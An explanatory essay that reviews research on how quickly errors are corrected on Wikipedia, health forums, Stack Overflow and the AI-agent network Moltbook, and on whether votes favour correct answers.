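To measure how long an error lasts on Wikipedia, researchers need to know when it was added, and the easiest way to know is to add it themselves.

In 2004, Alexander Halavais, an assistant professor, deliberately added false claims to Wikipedia, including that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. He expected such obscure errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours and told him off for making things up, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick*.

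The result may overstate how well Wikipedia catches false claims. The site lists all the edits made from each account or internet address, so an editor who catches one false claim can check the same contributor's other work. An editor may have found one of Halavais's errors and then found the others this way.

Magnus ran a more careful version in November and December 2007 and described it in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). Magnus added 36 false claims to 35 articles, nearly all about individual philosophers, and tried to leave as little as possible that would lead from one claim to another. The raw data, posted as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, record what happened to each claim over the next 48 hours.

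| Result within 48 hours | Claims | Time taken | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor removed it | 15 | 2 minutes to 21 hours | A wild dog mauled the young Kierkegaard; Turing had gout |
| An editor flagged it as doubtful | 3 | 1½ to 45 hours | Spinoza sold stolen jewelry |
| Neither | 18 | – | Leibniz wrote in a binary shorthand; McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose |

Despite Magnus's precautions, three editors made nine of the 15 removals, each in a run of three. The first removed the claim about Kierkegaard after two minutes and one about John Stuart Mill after nine. Magnus waited about an hour and a half, then put a different claim into the Mill article to test this editor's diligence, and the same editor removed that too. A second editor removed three claims, about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and T. H. Green, all about five hours after they went in. A third,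 who described mostly doing "vandal patrol" on their user page, removed three more in the order Magnus had entered them.

In each run, the first discovery probably led to the other two. Excluding those six follow-ups, editors removed nine of 30 claims (30%), compared with 42% of the full set. The public edit history lets editors follow a contributor from page to page, which is very useful against a vandal who attacks many articles in an evening. It helps much less with honest mistakes, which come one at a time from many people.

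The notes also show why editors removed the claims. One editor deleted a nickname that Magnus had invented for Heidegger, complaining of "undue weight to trivial assertion". Another sent an automated warning about adding material without a reliable source. Neither had to know that the claim was false. This approach is sensible, since few people know offhand whether Heidegger had a nickname, but it suggests that a false claim would have been more likely to survive with a footnote that looked reliable.

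*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. These figures cover only the false claims that somebody responded to. Editors removed fewer than half of the 36 claims during the two-day experiment, so the median repair time for the whole set was more than two days.

The claim about David Hume wrestling with local sportsmen shows how much repairs can depend on luck. It had been in place for almost 52 hours when an anonymous vandal changed a few nearby sentences into sexually explicit nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism at once and, two minutes later, marked the wrestling claim "citation needed". Without the vandal, the claim might have stayed much longer.

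Magnus repeated the experiment 15 years later. Wikipedia and its community had changed by then, but *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) reports "surprisingly similar results". This suggests that Wikipedia's tools and rules haven't made it much better at catching small falsehoods, but Magnus calls the method crude, and it couldn't have detected a modest improvement.

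The 2007 test also used an unusual sample. Most of the philosophers were famous and long dead, so their articles got more attention than a page about an obscure village but less than one about a serving politician. Every false claim was a new sentence or two without a source, which is easier to spot than two swapped digits.

A much larger experiment would raise ethical problems. For eight and a half hours, anyone who looked up Spinoza could read that he had dealt in stolen jewelry, and volunteers who hadn't agreed to take part spent their time cleaning up. Anderson adds that a bigger study would probably provoke a harsher and faster response from the community. It would then measure how Wikipedia reacts to an attack rather than how it handles everyday mistakes.

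### Bots, patrollers and people who know the subject

Wikipedia is much better at dealing with crude vandalism. As early as 2003, an IBM study found that editors usually repaired it so quickly that most users would never see its effects. Software now makes many of these repairs. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2018), an account of the site's earlier years, reports that 17 of the 20 most prolific editors were bots and that bots made about 16% of all edits.

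ClueBot NG is one of the most active anti-vandalism bots on the English Wikipedia. It scores new edits for signs of vandalism and automatically reverts those that score high enough. Patrollers catch some of what it misses, and editors with the page on their watchlists may catch more. Any remaining error stays until it is noticed by a reader who knows the subject or happens to check.

ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages to compare Wikipedia with and without the bot. The time to revert edits almost doubled while it was down. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually reverted those they had missed.

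People could therefore do the bot's job, but far more slowly. By the standing-errors formula, if vandals keep up the same pace and each bad edit lasts twice as long, the site will contain twice as much vandalism at any moment. The experiment doesn't show that the bot finds errors that people would never have caught.

Bots and patrollers examine edits, so they are most likely to catch an error when it is new. In Magnus's data, editors responded to 16 of the 36 claims within nine hours, but to only two of the remaining 20 in the next 39 hours. Once a change drops off the list of recent edits, it looks like the rest of the article, and few people have a reason to question it.

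A statement can also become unreliable without being edited, and then nothing appears on a watchlist or in a patroller's queue. Scientific papers are a good test of this, because journals publish a dated notice when they retract one.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers because of error, misconduct or another serious problem. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on 900 English Wikipedia pages. They searched about 824,000 versions of those pages to find when each citation appeared and what editors did about it.

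Of the 1,181 citations, 845 (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction. They had added the other 237 afterwards without any warning in the text, perhaps because they were using an old copy of the paper or had taken the reference from elsewhere. The remaining citations mentioned the retraction from the start.

By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations, added a warning to 103, and left 278, about a third, unchanged. The median repair time was 3.68 years (1,344 days), counting from the first day on which the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. The researchers excluded 83 citations that editors had fixed before the retraction. Unlike the two-hour median from Magnus's experiment, this figure accounts for citations that nobody had yet repaired. One of those unrepaired citations had stood for 6,107 days, or more than 16 years.

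The median repair time was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences (from only 60 citations), 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. The health figure, about five years, is the most worrying because people look up their illnesses on Wikipedia. Retracted health papers were also more than three times as likely as other health papers to appear there.

A statement that cites a retracted paper isn't always false. Only about half of the citations involved a paper withdrawn for fraud, error or unreliable results. Journals also retract papers over plagiarism or authorship disputes, and a plagiarized finding can be true. The researchers counted a citation as repaired only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text. A warning in the reference list alone didn't count, although a careful reader could have seen it. The 3.68 years is therefore the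 time Wikipedia takes to deal fully with a bad source, and some of the sentences citing those sources were probably true.

Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* includes comments on the study from Laura Kurek, who studies how editors maintain articles about the war in Ukraine. Kurek notes that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. "Wikipedia eventually gets it right," Kurek says, while agreeing that nearly four years is a substantial delay. Haohan Shi, who led the study, replies that the share is small because retractions are rare. Shi has the better argument about error correction, because the share may be low simply because few bad sources get in, even if editors are slow to remove them.

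The study also looked for features that went with faster repair and reported the associations as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, among citations still unrepaired at a given moment, those with the feature were being repaired at twice the rate of those without it.

| Feature of the citation | Hazard ratio for repair |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot had flagged it | 2.34 |
| Anyone could read the paper free of charge | 1.68 |
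| The article noted controversy about the paper when first citing it | 1.63 |
| More mentions of the paper on Twitter/X | 1.62, fading with time |
| The Wikipedia page belonged to more categories | 1.27 |
| Other scientists had cited the paper more often | 0.85 |
| More people had edited the page | No significant association |

For the features that come in amounts, such as mentions and categories, each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation.

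RetractionBot downloads Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers, compares it with the papers that Wikipedia cites and adds a notice to the reference list when it finds a match. It doesn't rewrite the article, so an editor still has to decide whether to remove the sentence, keep it with a warning or cite a better source. The high ratio suggests that editors are often willing to do this once they know about the problem, and that most of the delay comes before anyone has noticed. The researchers compared each citation's rate of repair before and after the flag. Otherwise flagged citations would have seemed to last unusually long, because a citation has to remain unrepaired until the bot flags it. But they didn't assign flags at random, so some of the association could have another cause.

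The result for the number of editors is more surprising, because Wikipedia's defenders often argue, as programmers do about software, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." But a page can have hundreds of editors without any of them rereading its footnotes. The ratio for categories may have a similar explanation. Shi and colleagues suggest that experienced volunteers who do systematic clean-up find well-categorised pages more easily, and a few of these volunteers may correct more errors than a large number of other editors.

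### Hoaxes that lasted

A hoax is a harder case, because its author wants it to survive. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied more than 20,000 hoax articles about people, things or events that never existed. They measured how long each one lasted, how many readers it had and how often other websites linked to it, and found that most had a negligible impact. This fits the general picture of fast repair, but their collection could include only hoaxes that somebody had found, and the most convincing ones may still be on Wikipedia.

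For more than a decade, Wikipedia had a hoax article about Alan MacMasters, a Scottish-educated inventor of the toaster who supposedly lived from 1865 to 1927. According to Inverse, the article's photograph, story about a drunken epiphany and handful of citations were all made up. The citations probably helped the hoax last, since editors removed many of Magnus's false claims for having none.

Small fabrications can also last. According to Wikipedia's article on its own reliability, a made-up nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, survived for six years and spread to newspapers and books. An editor who doubted the nickname could then find it in print, as with the release date of the Casio watch.

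### Whether disagreement makes better articles

Public argument might help correct errors that patrollers miss, because an opponent has a motive to look for weak points. To test this, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined about 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. The researchers guessed editors' politics from the articles they worked on, giving scores near +1 to those who wrote mostly in articles about American conservatism and near −1 to those who wrote mostly in articles about American liberalism. In a survey, these scores matched the party that editors said they supported only loosely, with a correlation of 0.35 among 28 people.

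The researchers measured an article's polarization by the variance of its editors' scores, which is low when the editors all lean the same way and high when they are spread across the spectrum. Articles with more polarized editors had higher quality ratings, especially on politics. A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 18.6 for political articles, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science.

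The odds increase by a factor of 18.6 for each one-unit rise in polarization, but one unit is the largest difference the scale allows. It separates a team in perfect agreement from one split evenly between the two extremes. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If polarization rose by that much, the odds would increase by a factor of 18.6 to the power of 0.04, or about 1.12, which is a useful but modest improvement of 12%.

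The talk pages give some idea of how this might work. Polarized teams argued at greater length and appealed more often to Wikipedia's written policies. They discussed fewer subjects but in more varied language, and had fewer toxic exchanges, perhaps because neither side could silence the other. This is close to what Zuckerman describes, and better than most people would expect of political arguments online.

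A computer program rated the articles by predicting each one's place on Wikipedia's quality scale from features of the text. It didn't check whether the statements were true, so a long, well-organized article could score highly and still contain a wrong date. Good articles might also attract editors from both sides, although the researchers allowed for length, number of edits and several other differences.

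Some evidence from other languages supports the idea. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares the Wikipedias written in Serbo-Croatian and its close relatives. In the Serbian edition, people saw the political divisions among editors as a strength. An open talk page does little good if all the remaining editors agree, and the study also describes how a few users can gain control of a small edition, which allows misinformation to persist.

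But more disagreement doesn't always make an article better. *Recent research* (2023), in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, describes a study of how articles on contested subjects changed between 2001 and 2020. All nine of the articles summarised in the paper, including the one on homeopathy, moved away from fringe views. The study attributes this partly to early disputes over what the rules meant, which discouraged some kinds of editors from taking part and encouraged others. Sanger would see this as one side driving out the other, and he might be right. But on homeopathy the side that won had the better evidence, so keeping every disagreement going for the sake of balance would have made the article worse.

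### An election year

Politicians' pages have plenty of readers, editors and people with a reason to distort them. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, followed the pages of American politicians through the 2024 presidential election and classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. Editing increased around major political events, and so did revert risk, a computer's estimate of how likely editors are to revert a change. Republicans' pages, particularly Donald Trump's, had more edits and higher revert risk than Democrats' pages.

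Editors responded quickly to the high-risk edits. This is unsurprising, because a high score means that an edit resembles those that editors usually revert. Problematic material with a lower score could stay for extended periods. Overt misinformation was rare, at about 1% of the classified edits, and even those cases had more to do with biased language than with false facts.

Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing*, an earlier study of politicians' pages, similarly concluded that distorting Wikipedia on purpose is very difficult, but that editors applied their standards of objectivity inconsistently between rival candidates. Editors will probably remove an invented criminal conviction from a senator's page within minutes. They may leave descriptions of one senator as "outspoken" and another as "divisive" in place for much longer, and it's debatable whether either word is an error.

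### Which errors last

How quickly Wikipedia repairs an error seems to depend mostly on whether something draws an editor's attention to it, and surprisingly little on how much the error matters. Obscene nonsense in the Hume article disappeared at once, although it was harmless because nobody would believe it. A withdrawn medical paper could mislead a patient, but half of the citations to such papers stayed for more than five years.

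The wrong date for the Kelder Bridge would have a reasonable chance of a quick repair, because a patroller might notice an unexplained change to a number and undo it on principle. If nobody did so in the first day or so, a correction would become much less likely. The error might then remain until a local historian noticed it, someone saw that it contradicted another article, or vandalism in the next paragraph drew an editor's attention. No study has measured how long such errors last on average, but the encyclopedia must contain thousands of off-by-one numbers, which suggests that they last a long time.

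This limits Zuckerman's argument but doesn't refute it. Readers can use the edit history and talk page to see whether a sentence has survived any challenges. Its age alone is much weaker evidence that it is true, since a fictitious inventor of the toaster stayed in Wikipedia for more than ten years.

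## Whether replies and comments correct mistakes in forums

A Wikipedia editor who finds an error can remove it, but most forum users can only reply to it, which leaves the error in place. A reply therefore helps only if it persuades the author to change the post, or if later readers see the reply and believe it.

### Health advice

Some of the best evidence on the accuracy of forums comes from health forums, because doctors can grade the advice. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) asked 17 people, eight of them doctors, to assess 25 discussions about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient, three sites popular in Britain. Assessors marked each discussion from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on accuracy, completeness, good sense, usefulness and whether the person asking would act appropriately.

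Of the 78 complete assessments, 63 totalled 15 or better, and only three totalled more than 20. Cole and colleagues conclude that good information outnumbered bad by about four to one. That ratio is a little generous, because a discussion given the middle mark on all five questions would score 15 and count as good. Just over half of the individual marks were a 1 or a 2.

The assessors also disagreed with each other. On Mumsnet, a mother asked whether five months was too young to expose her baby to chickenpox on purpose. Some parents saw little harm in it and others told her not to. One doctor gave the discussion a total of 10 and another gave it 23, close to the worst possible score. The mother finally wrote that the ideal age was two to six years, so she seems to have listened to the better advice. On Reddit, a parent posted a photo of a child's spots. Two assessors called some of the replies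 very inaccurate. Other replies said to see a doctor, and the parent later reported doing so.

Cole and colleagues say that the forums with the most inaccurate information also had comments that counterbalanced it. They based this on their impression from reading the discussions and didn't count how often it happened. They also left out questions with fewer than two replies, where hardly anyone could have objected to bad advice. Other users can also easily overlook missing advice. For example, a family doctor gave a discussion of HIV and depression a poor score because nobody had suggested professional help.

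In *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn (2023) did count corrections, and their results look much worse. They studied two Italian Facebook groups about mental health, one led by experts and the other by peers. Two psychologists read 1,534 posts and comments from 144 threads and found misinformation in 401 of them (26.1%). Only 31 threads had none. Somebody corrected the misinformation in 29 threads, but at least some of it went uncorrected in the other 84 (58.3% of all threads).

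The expert-led group did better, and errors in the opening post were much more likely to be corrected than errors further down the thread. The middle row of this table is the last row minus the first, so it assumes that the study counted corrections the same way in both.

| Threads in which somebody corrected misinformation | Peer-led group | Expert-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Opening post contained it | 9 of 28 (32%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
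| Only later comments contained it | 1 of 32 (3%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| All threads with misinformation | 10 of 60 (17%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |

One possible reason for the difference is that everyone who opens a thread sees the first post, while probably fewer people read the ninth comment. A simpler reason may be that the psychologists coded only comments made directly under the post, not replies to those comments. Someone who wants to correct a comment would naturally reply to it, so the study may have missed many such corrections. The psychologists also couldn't see anything that moderators had deleted. The groups therefore probably dealt with misinformation better than these figures suggest.

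Moderators corrected mistakes more often than other members did, in 11 of their 61 messages (18%) compared with 72 of 1,473 (4.9%). Other members still made most of the corrections because they wrote nearly all the messages. Misinformation appeared in 24.6% of moderators' messages and 26.2% of other members' messages, so the two groups were about equally accurate. This suggests that giving someone the job of objecting may help a group more than having a member who is always right.

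An older study, published in the medical journal BMJ in 2006, reached a much more positive conclusion. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam examined 4,600 messages sent to a breast cancer mailing list and judged only ten to be false or misleading. Other participants corrected seven of those ten, in about four and a half hours on average.

Much of the gap between 0.2% and 26.1% probably comes from how each study defined an error. Bizzotto and colleagues classed more than half of the Italian cases, 225 of 401, as context misinformation, meaning that the speaker lacked the knowledge or standing to say something. For example, one member might tell another that their symptoms might be those of an anxiety disorder. The suggestion could easily be right, and few members would think to correct it. Only 118 messages, or 7.7% of the total, contained claims counted as false because they lacked scientific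 evidence, such as recommendations of herbal cures for psychiatric symptoms.

The rate of misinformation also varies with what messages are about. In the Italian groups, 60.3% of the messages about complementary and alternative medicine contained misinformation, but only 9.2% of those offering emotional support did. A group whose members mostly comfort one another will look accurate because they make few claims that could be false.

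Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues (2025), in *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, reviewed 14 articles and found more evidence of poor information than of good. Most of the advice about sickle cell disease was medically inaccurate, but discussions of endometriosis contained little misinformation. Five of the articles looked only for misinformation, which biases the overall result towards poor information. The review also reports that users often corrected each other, but it cites only three articles for this, including the study by Cole and colleagues.

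At most one of these studies, the one on the mailing list, followed errors until somebody corrected them or everyone had stopped reading. The studies suggest that people in health forums sometimes correct each other, but often don't.

### Outdated answers on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's dated records let researchers see what happens after somebody objects to an answer. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* searched comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated", and found 52,177 answers that somebody seemed to have called obsolete. In a sample of these, about a quarter were false alarms. The researchers kept sampling until they had 669 answers that really were obsolete.

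For 58.4% of the 52,177 answers, the objecting comment came within 24 hours, so these answers were probably out of date when their authors posted them. One author used an obsolete command, got a comment about it within two minutes and corrected the answer.

Such an outcome was unusual. Users updated only 20.5% of the 669 answers and added a new answer instead in 6.3% of cases, so at least 73% got neither. When somebody did act, it took 118 days on average, so a mistake that users notice quickly can still take months to fix.

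Commenters who had not previously taken part in the discussion spotted 38.2% of the obsolete answers, while the answers' authors spotted 24.3%. Authors may have left the site or changed fields. In a discussion of how to handle old answers, one user wrote, "I don't want to have to regularly rework my answers."

The low rate of updates is less harmful than it looks. In 44.8% of cases the comment gave an up-to-date solution, so a reader who looked at the comments could still get the right answer. Also, 63.8% of the obsolete answers were still usable with older software, and replacing them could have hurt people who had to maintain an old system.

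But the study could find only answers that somebody had flagged, and people probably read a new answer more closely than one from six years ago. Nobody knows how many obsolete answers users never catch, so the 58.4% doesn't show that they catch most of them on the first day. The study also made one check that didn't depend on comments, using RFCs, the numbered documents in which engineers publish internet standards. A new RFC can formally replace an old one. The study found 10,793 answers that mentioned a replaced RFC, and users had updated only 611 of them, or 5.7%. Mentioning an old standard is sometimes harmless, but the figure suggests that users update unflagged answers even less often than flagged ones.

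### What reviewers do with a proposed repair

A visitor with little reputation can only suggest an edit. The edit generally takes effect once two reviewers approve it and is discarded once two reject it. If reviewers rejected most suggestions, that would explain why so many answers stay out of date.

Replies and comments don't correct mistakes in forums. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.9 million suggested edits made between 2011 and May 2023, of which reviewers had rejected only 15.67%. The researchers read 690 of the rejected edits to find out what was wrong with each.

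| Main problem with the rejected edit | Share of 690 |
|---|---|
| Trivial or unwanted changes to formatting, grammar or wording | 52.6% |
| Spam, self-promotion, vandalism, nonsense or abuse | 13.0% |
| Unneeded or harmful changes to code, false corrections, or loss of essential text | 12.5% |
| A question put into the post | 11.4% |
| A comment, another solution or a note on the post's status | 8.4% |

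Most of these refusals did not harm accuracy, and some protected it. The sample includes 13 edits that were meant to fix a technical error but introduced a wrong statement instead, and 12 that broke the syntax of working code. On Wikipedia, edits like these would usually have gone live immediately and stayed up until somebody reverted them.

Reviewers also rejected some useful information. Seven of the 690 edits (1%) were "status updates", such as a note that a method is now deprecated in favour of another. Shanto and colleagues explain that such a note belongs in a comment or a new answer. This keeps the author's text intact, but it sends the warning to the comments, where the earlier study found many warnings that weren't followed by a repair. If that share holds for all rejections, reviewers turned away about 6,000 such notes in 12 years, so rejections can explain only a small part of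 the problem. The more likely explanation is that people who notice an obsolete answer rarely try to edit it.

The reviewers' workload could still slow corrections, since they have to read every suggestion to find the one in six that they will reject. Shanto and colleagues built a program that ranks suggestions by risk, relying heavily on how many of the contributor's past edits reviewers accepted. It sent 52.3% of the edits for priority review, and these included 80.8% of the edits that reviewers had rejected. On a separate test, it caught 78.0% of the rejected edits, while the best of three general-purpose language models caught 31.2%, but those models were GPT-4o and others of its generation. The program also learned to predict reviewers' decisions, which aren't always right. A correct edit from a newcomer with no record could be placed near the back of the queue or treated with more suspicion.

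### A forum without people

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and can post and reply on their own. It opened in late January 2026. People can watch, but only agents can join. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a site much like Reddit, with communities for different topics, comments, votes and a reputation score called karma. This makes it a useful test of whether these features are enough to produce corrections without human users.

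*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) paired five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy. The Moltbook data covered the site's first three weeks. The Reddit comments dated from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. A program looked for challenges, meaning replies that contained phrases such as "source?" or "that's wrong", and recorded what happened next.

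| Average of five communities | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that replied to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that got any direct reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that led to a longer exchange | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| Challenges that the author answered with a repair, by keyword | 2.6% | 0% |

The zero at the bottom doesn't mean that Moltbook had no repairs, because the program missed many and found very few even on Reddit. It recognised a repair by phrases such as "I meant", "my mistake" and "fair point", so it missed authors who supplied evidence or explained themselves without using one of them. When people checked its work, 91% of the repairs it had found were real, but it had found only 48% of the real ones (its recall).

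The researchers therefore asked two language models to judge whole exchanges. GPT-5.4 found a substantive repair after 47.4% of challenges in a Reddit sample and 2.4% of challenges on Moltbook. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stricter, finding repairs after 22.2% and 1.5%. A human annotator found repairs after four of 55 Moltbook challenges (7.3%), including one where a third agent answered. The models disagree too much to establish the true rate on either site, but both models and the annotator found a far lower rate on Moltbook than either model found on Reddit.

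The search for challenges had problems too. In the paper's own example of an agent ignoring a challenge, the supposed challenger writes "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules." The program probably picked this comment because its list of phrases included "stop" and "rule". The comment reads more like an elaboration than an objection, so the first agent had little to answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed ambiguous words like these from the list, the number of Moltbook challenges fell from 1,006 to 231. The share of Moltbook authors who returned barely changed, at 1.5%, compared with 44.5% on Reddit.

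Moltbook was also very new, but that may not explain its low rate of answering, since challenged authors returned 39.6% of the time even in the first six months of each Reddit community.

The 40.9% includes Reddit users who came back for reasons other than being challenged. Users returned after 43.5% of challenges and 37.4% of ordinary replies at a similar depth in the same thread, so the challenge itself added only about six percentage points. People mostly return because they are having a conversation, and corrections happen along the way, but there is very little conversation on Moltbook.

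Other research on the site has similar findings. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they objected when others broke a community's norms but tended to disengage rather than escalate a conflict. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the site as closer to a broadcast forum, where many agents post and few interact. It attributes this to the platform and to how people set up the agents, which show little sign of lasting memory or relationships, and not necessarily to poor language skills.

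### Showing the agent the objection

To test that explanation, Zhang and colleagues gave four language models a claim to defend. In some trials they showed the model a written challenge to the claim, and in others they told it only that a reply existed. They also varied whether the model got a notification, and collected 12,000 responses from each model.

GPT-5.4 used repair phrases in about 41% of its responses when it could read the challenge and in about 8% when it couldn't. A notification added only about four percentage points. A friendly comment of the same length, included to test whether longer text alone prompted more polite language, left the rate at about 7%. All four models used more repair phrases when they could read the challenge, by 7 to 42 percentage points.

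The experiment shows that the models could produce the language of a repair, so the silence on Moltbook is probably due in large part to agents not going back to read their replies. The people who set up an agent could fairly easily have it check its old threads. Nobody has yet run the same models on a site where agents do this, which would be a better test.

The test also counted phrases such as "fair point", so a model that gave in to a mistaken challenge would have scored as well as one that corrected a real error. In the stricter search, eight Moltbook authors returned after a challenge, and GPT-5.4 judged that five of them had made a substantive repair. Among the others, one made a joke about a computer error and another offered generic praise and promoted itself. Eight cases are far too few to show that agents repair well once they return.

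*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that replies correct mistakes. It put agents into debates in which only some had received misinformation. Misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one in only 10% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the mix of agents. For Llama-3.3, the figure rose from 15% with two opponents that hadn't received misinformation to 36% with four. GPT-OSS was no more likely to change its answer when more agents disagreed with it. Because these were debates, nobody had to arrange for the agents to come back, yet most still kept the wrong answer.

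### What a correction does for onlookers

An author's refusal to admit a mistake matters less if everyone else reads the reply correcting it. A popular thread may have many more readers than writers, and those readers have less pride at stake than the person who made the mistake.

In *See Something, Say Something* (2018), Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga showed people a simulated Facebook feed that contained misinformation about the Zika virus. Some participants then saw accurate news stories that Facebook's software appeared to have selected, and others saw accurate stories that other users had posted. Both kinds of correction reduced false beliefs by about the same amount. They also worked on people inclined to believe conspiracy theories, who might be expected to dismiss any correction.

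The users in this experiment supported their objection with a news story, but many forum replies give no such support. If a reply says only "that's wrong", readers can't tell which of two strangers to believe. But on Stack Overflow, 78.6% of commenters who called an answer obsolete gave some evidence, such as a version number or a link.

An experiment can also guarantee that a correction is present, which a forum can't. In the Italian Facebook groups, about a quarter of the threads with misinformation got a correction. If every thread had the same number of readers and a correction halved the number who believed the false claim, corrections would have reduced false belief across all these threads by only an eighth. Correcting twice as many threads would double that reduction, and so would making every existing correction completely convincing.

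## Whether votes favour correct answers

Most people who read a forum thread never reply to it, but many can vote. On Stack Overflow, votes decide which answer readers see first. If votes favour correct answers, a wrong one can move down the page without anybody editing it or persuading its author that it is wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

There is a good mathematical reason to expect votes to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published the first such theorem in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and the voters err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

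P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The rest of the expression is the probability that exactly those k voters are right and everyone else is wrong. The sum covers every way more than half can be right.

Suppose 11 people vote on whether the Kelder Bridge opened in 1913 or 1931, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority then has about a 75% chance of being right, which is higher than any single voter's. With 101 such voters, the chance rises to about 98%.

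The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a group of 11 will be right about 25% of the time, and a larger crowd will do even worse. Voters could easily be this unreliable on a question that has a tempting wrong answer.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose the first person votes honestly, and each later voter either copies that vote or makes up their own mind.

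| Chance that each later voter copies the first | Majority right, 11 voters | Majority right, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 98% |
| 25% | 68% | 65% |
| 50% | 62% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

If half the later voters copy earlier votes, the crowd loses nearly all its benefit. Adding more voters then makes the result slightly worse, because a few independent voters are less likely to outvote a bad start. A score of +101 looks far more convincing than +1, but it may contain little more information.

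In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that making voters competent fundamentally conflicts with keeping them independent. If all 11 people look up the bridge in the same article, and the article has a 90% chance of being right, the majority will be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for independent guessers. But a million readers of the article would still be right only 90% of the time. AI models that learned from the same text could similarly share mistakes.

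### One planted vote

Herding, or following the votes already visible, is hard to detect by watching a forum, because a comment with many early upvotes may get more because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, solved this problem by assigning first votes at random. Over five months, they gave each of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit one upvote, one downvote or no vote.

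According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if the comment had been left alone. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also attracted extra upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better, and the two effects cancelled out over the long run.

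The planted votes seem to have changed at least some people's opinions of the comments, because the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the researchers found little evidence that the planted votes drew in a different sort of voter.

This asymmetry helps anyone who wants to promote a false claim. An upvote from a friend or a second account has a lasting effect, while other users tend to offset an opponent's unfair downvote. They may offset deserved downvotes too, since someone who sees a false comment at −1 might feel sorry for its author. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers measured how much people liked comments and didn't check whether the comments were true. In any case, a 25% boost is too small to lift a poor comment above one that is three times as popular.

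Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. The IT result is mildly encouraging for a programming forum. Matthew Jackson, an economist who wasn't involved in the study, wondered whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is. Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence, asked whether the asymmetry came from a general habit of positive voting on that site.

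### Answers at the top of the page

Stack Overflow and the other question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network put the highest-scoring answer first by default. An early upvote can therefore attract more votes by moving the answer up the page, even if nobody looks at the score.

*The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to see what best predicted which answer people would choose. The two strongest predictors were an answer's place on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. Both mattered more as the number of answers grew, probably because few people will read 12 answers carefully before voting. An answer's absolute length had a slightly negative association with votes, so people seem to favour answers that are long compared with the others rather than long answers in general.

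Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although accepting an answer doesn't improve its text. Askers relied on position and length even more than voters did. Stack Overflow used to pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, which must have made these biases worse. It announced the end of this practice in *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers* and now sorts answers strictly by votes.

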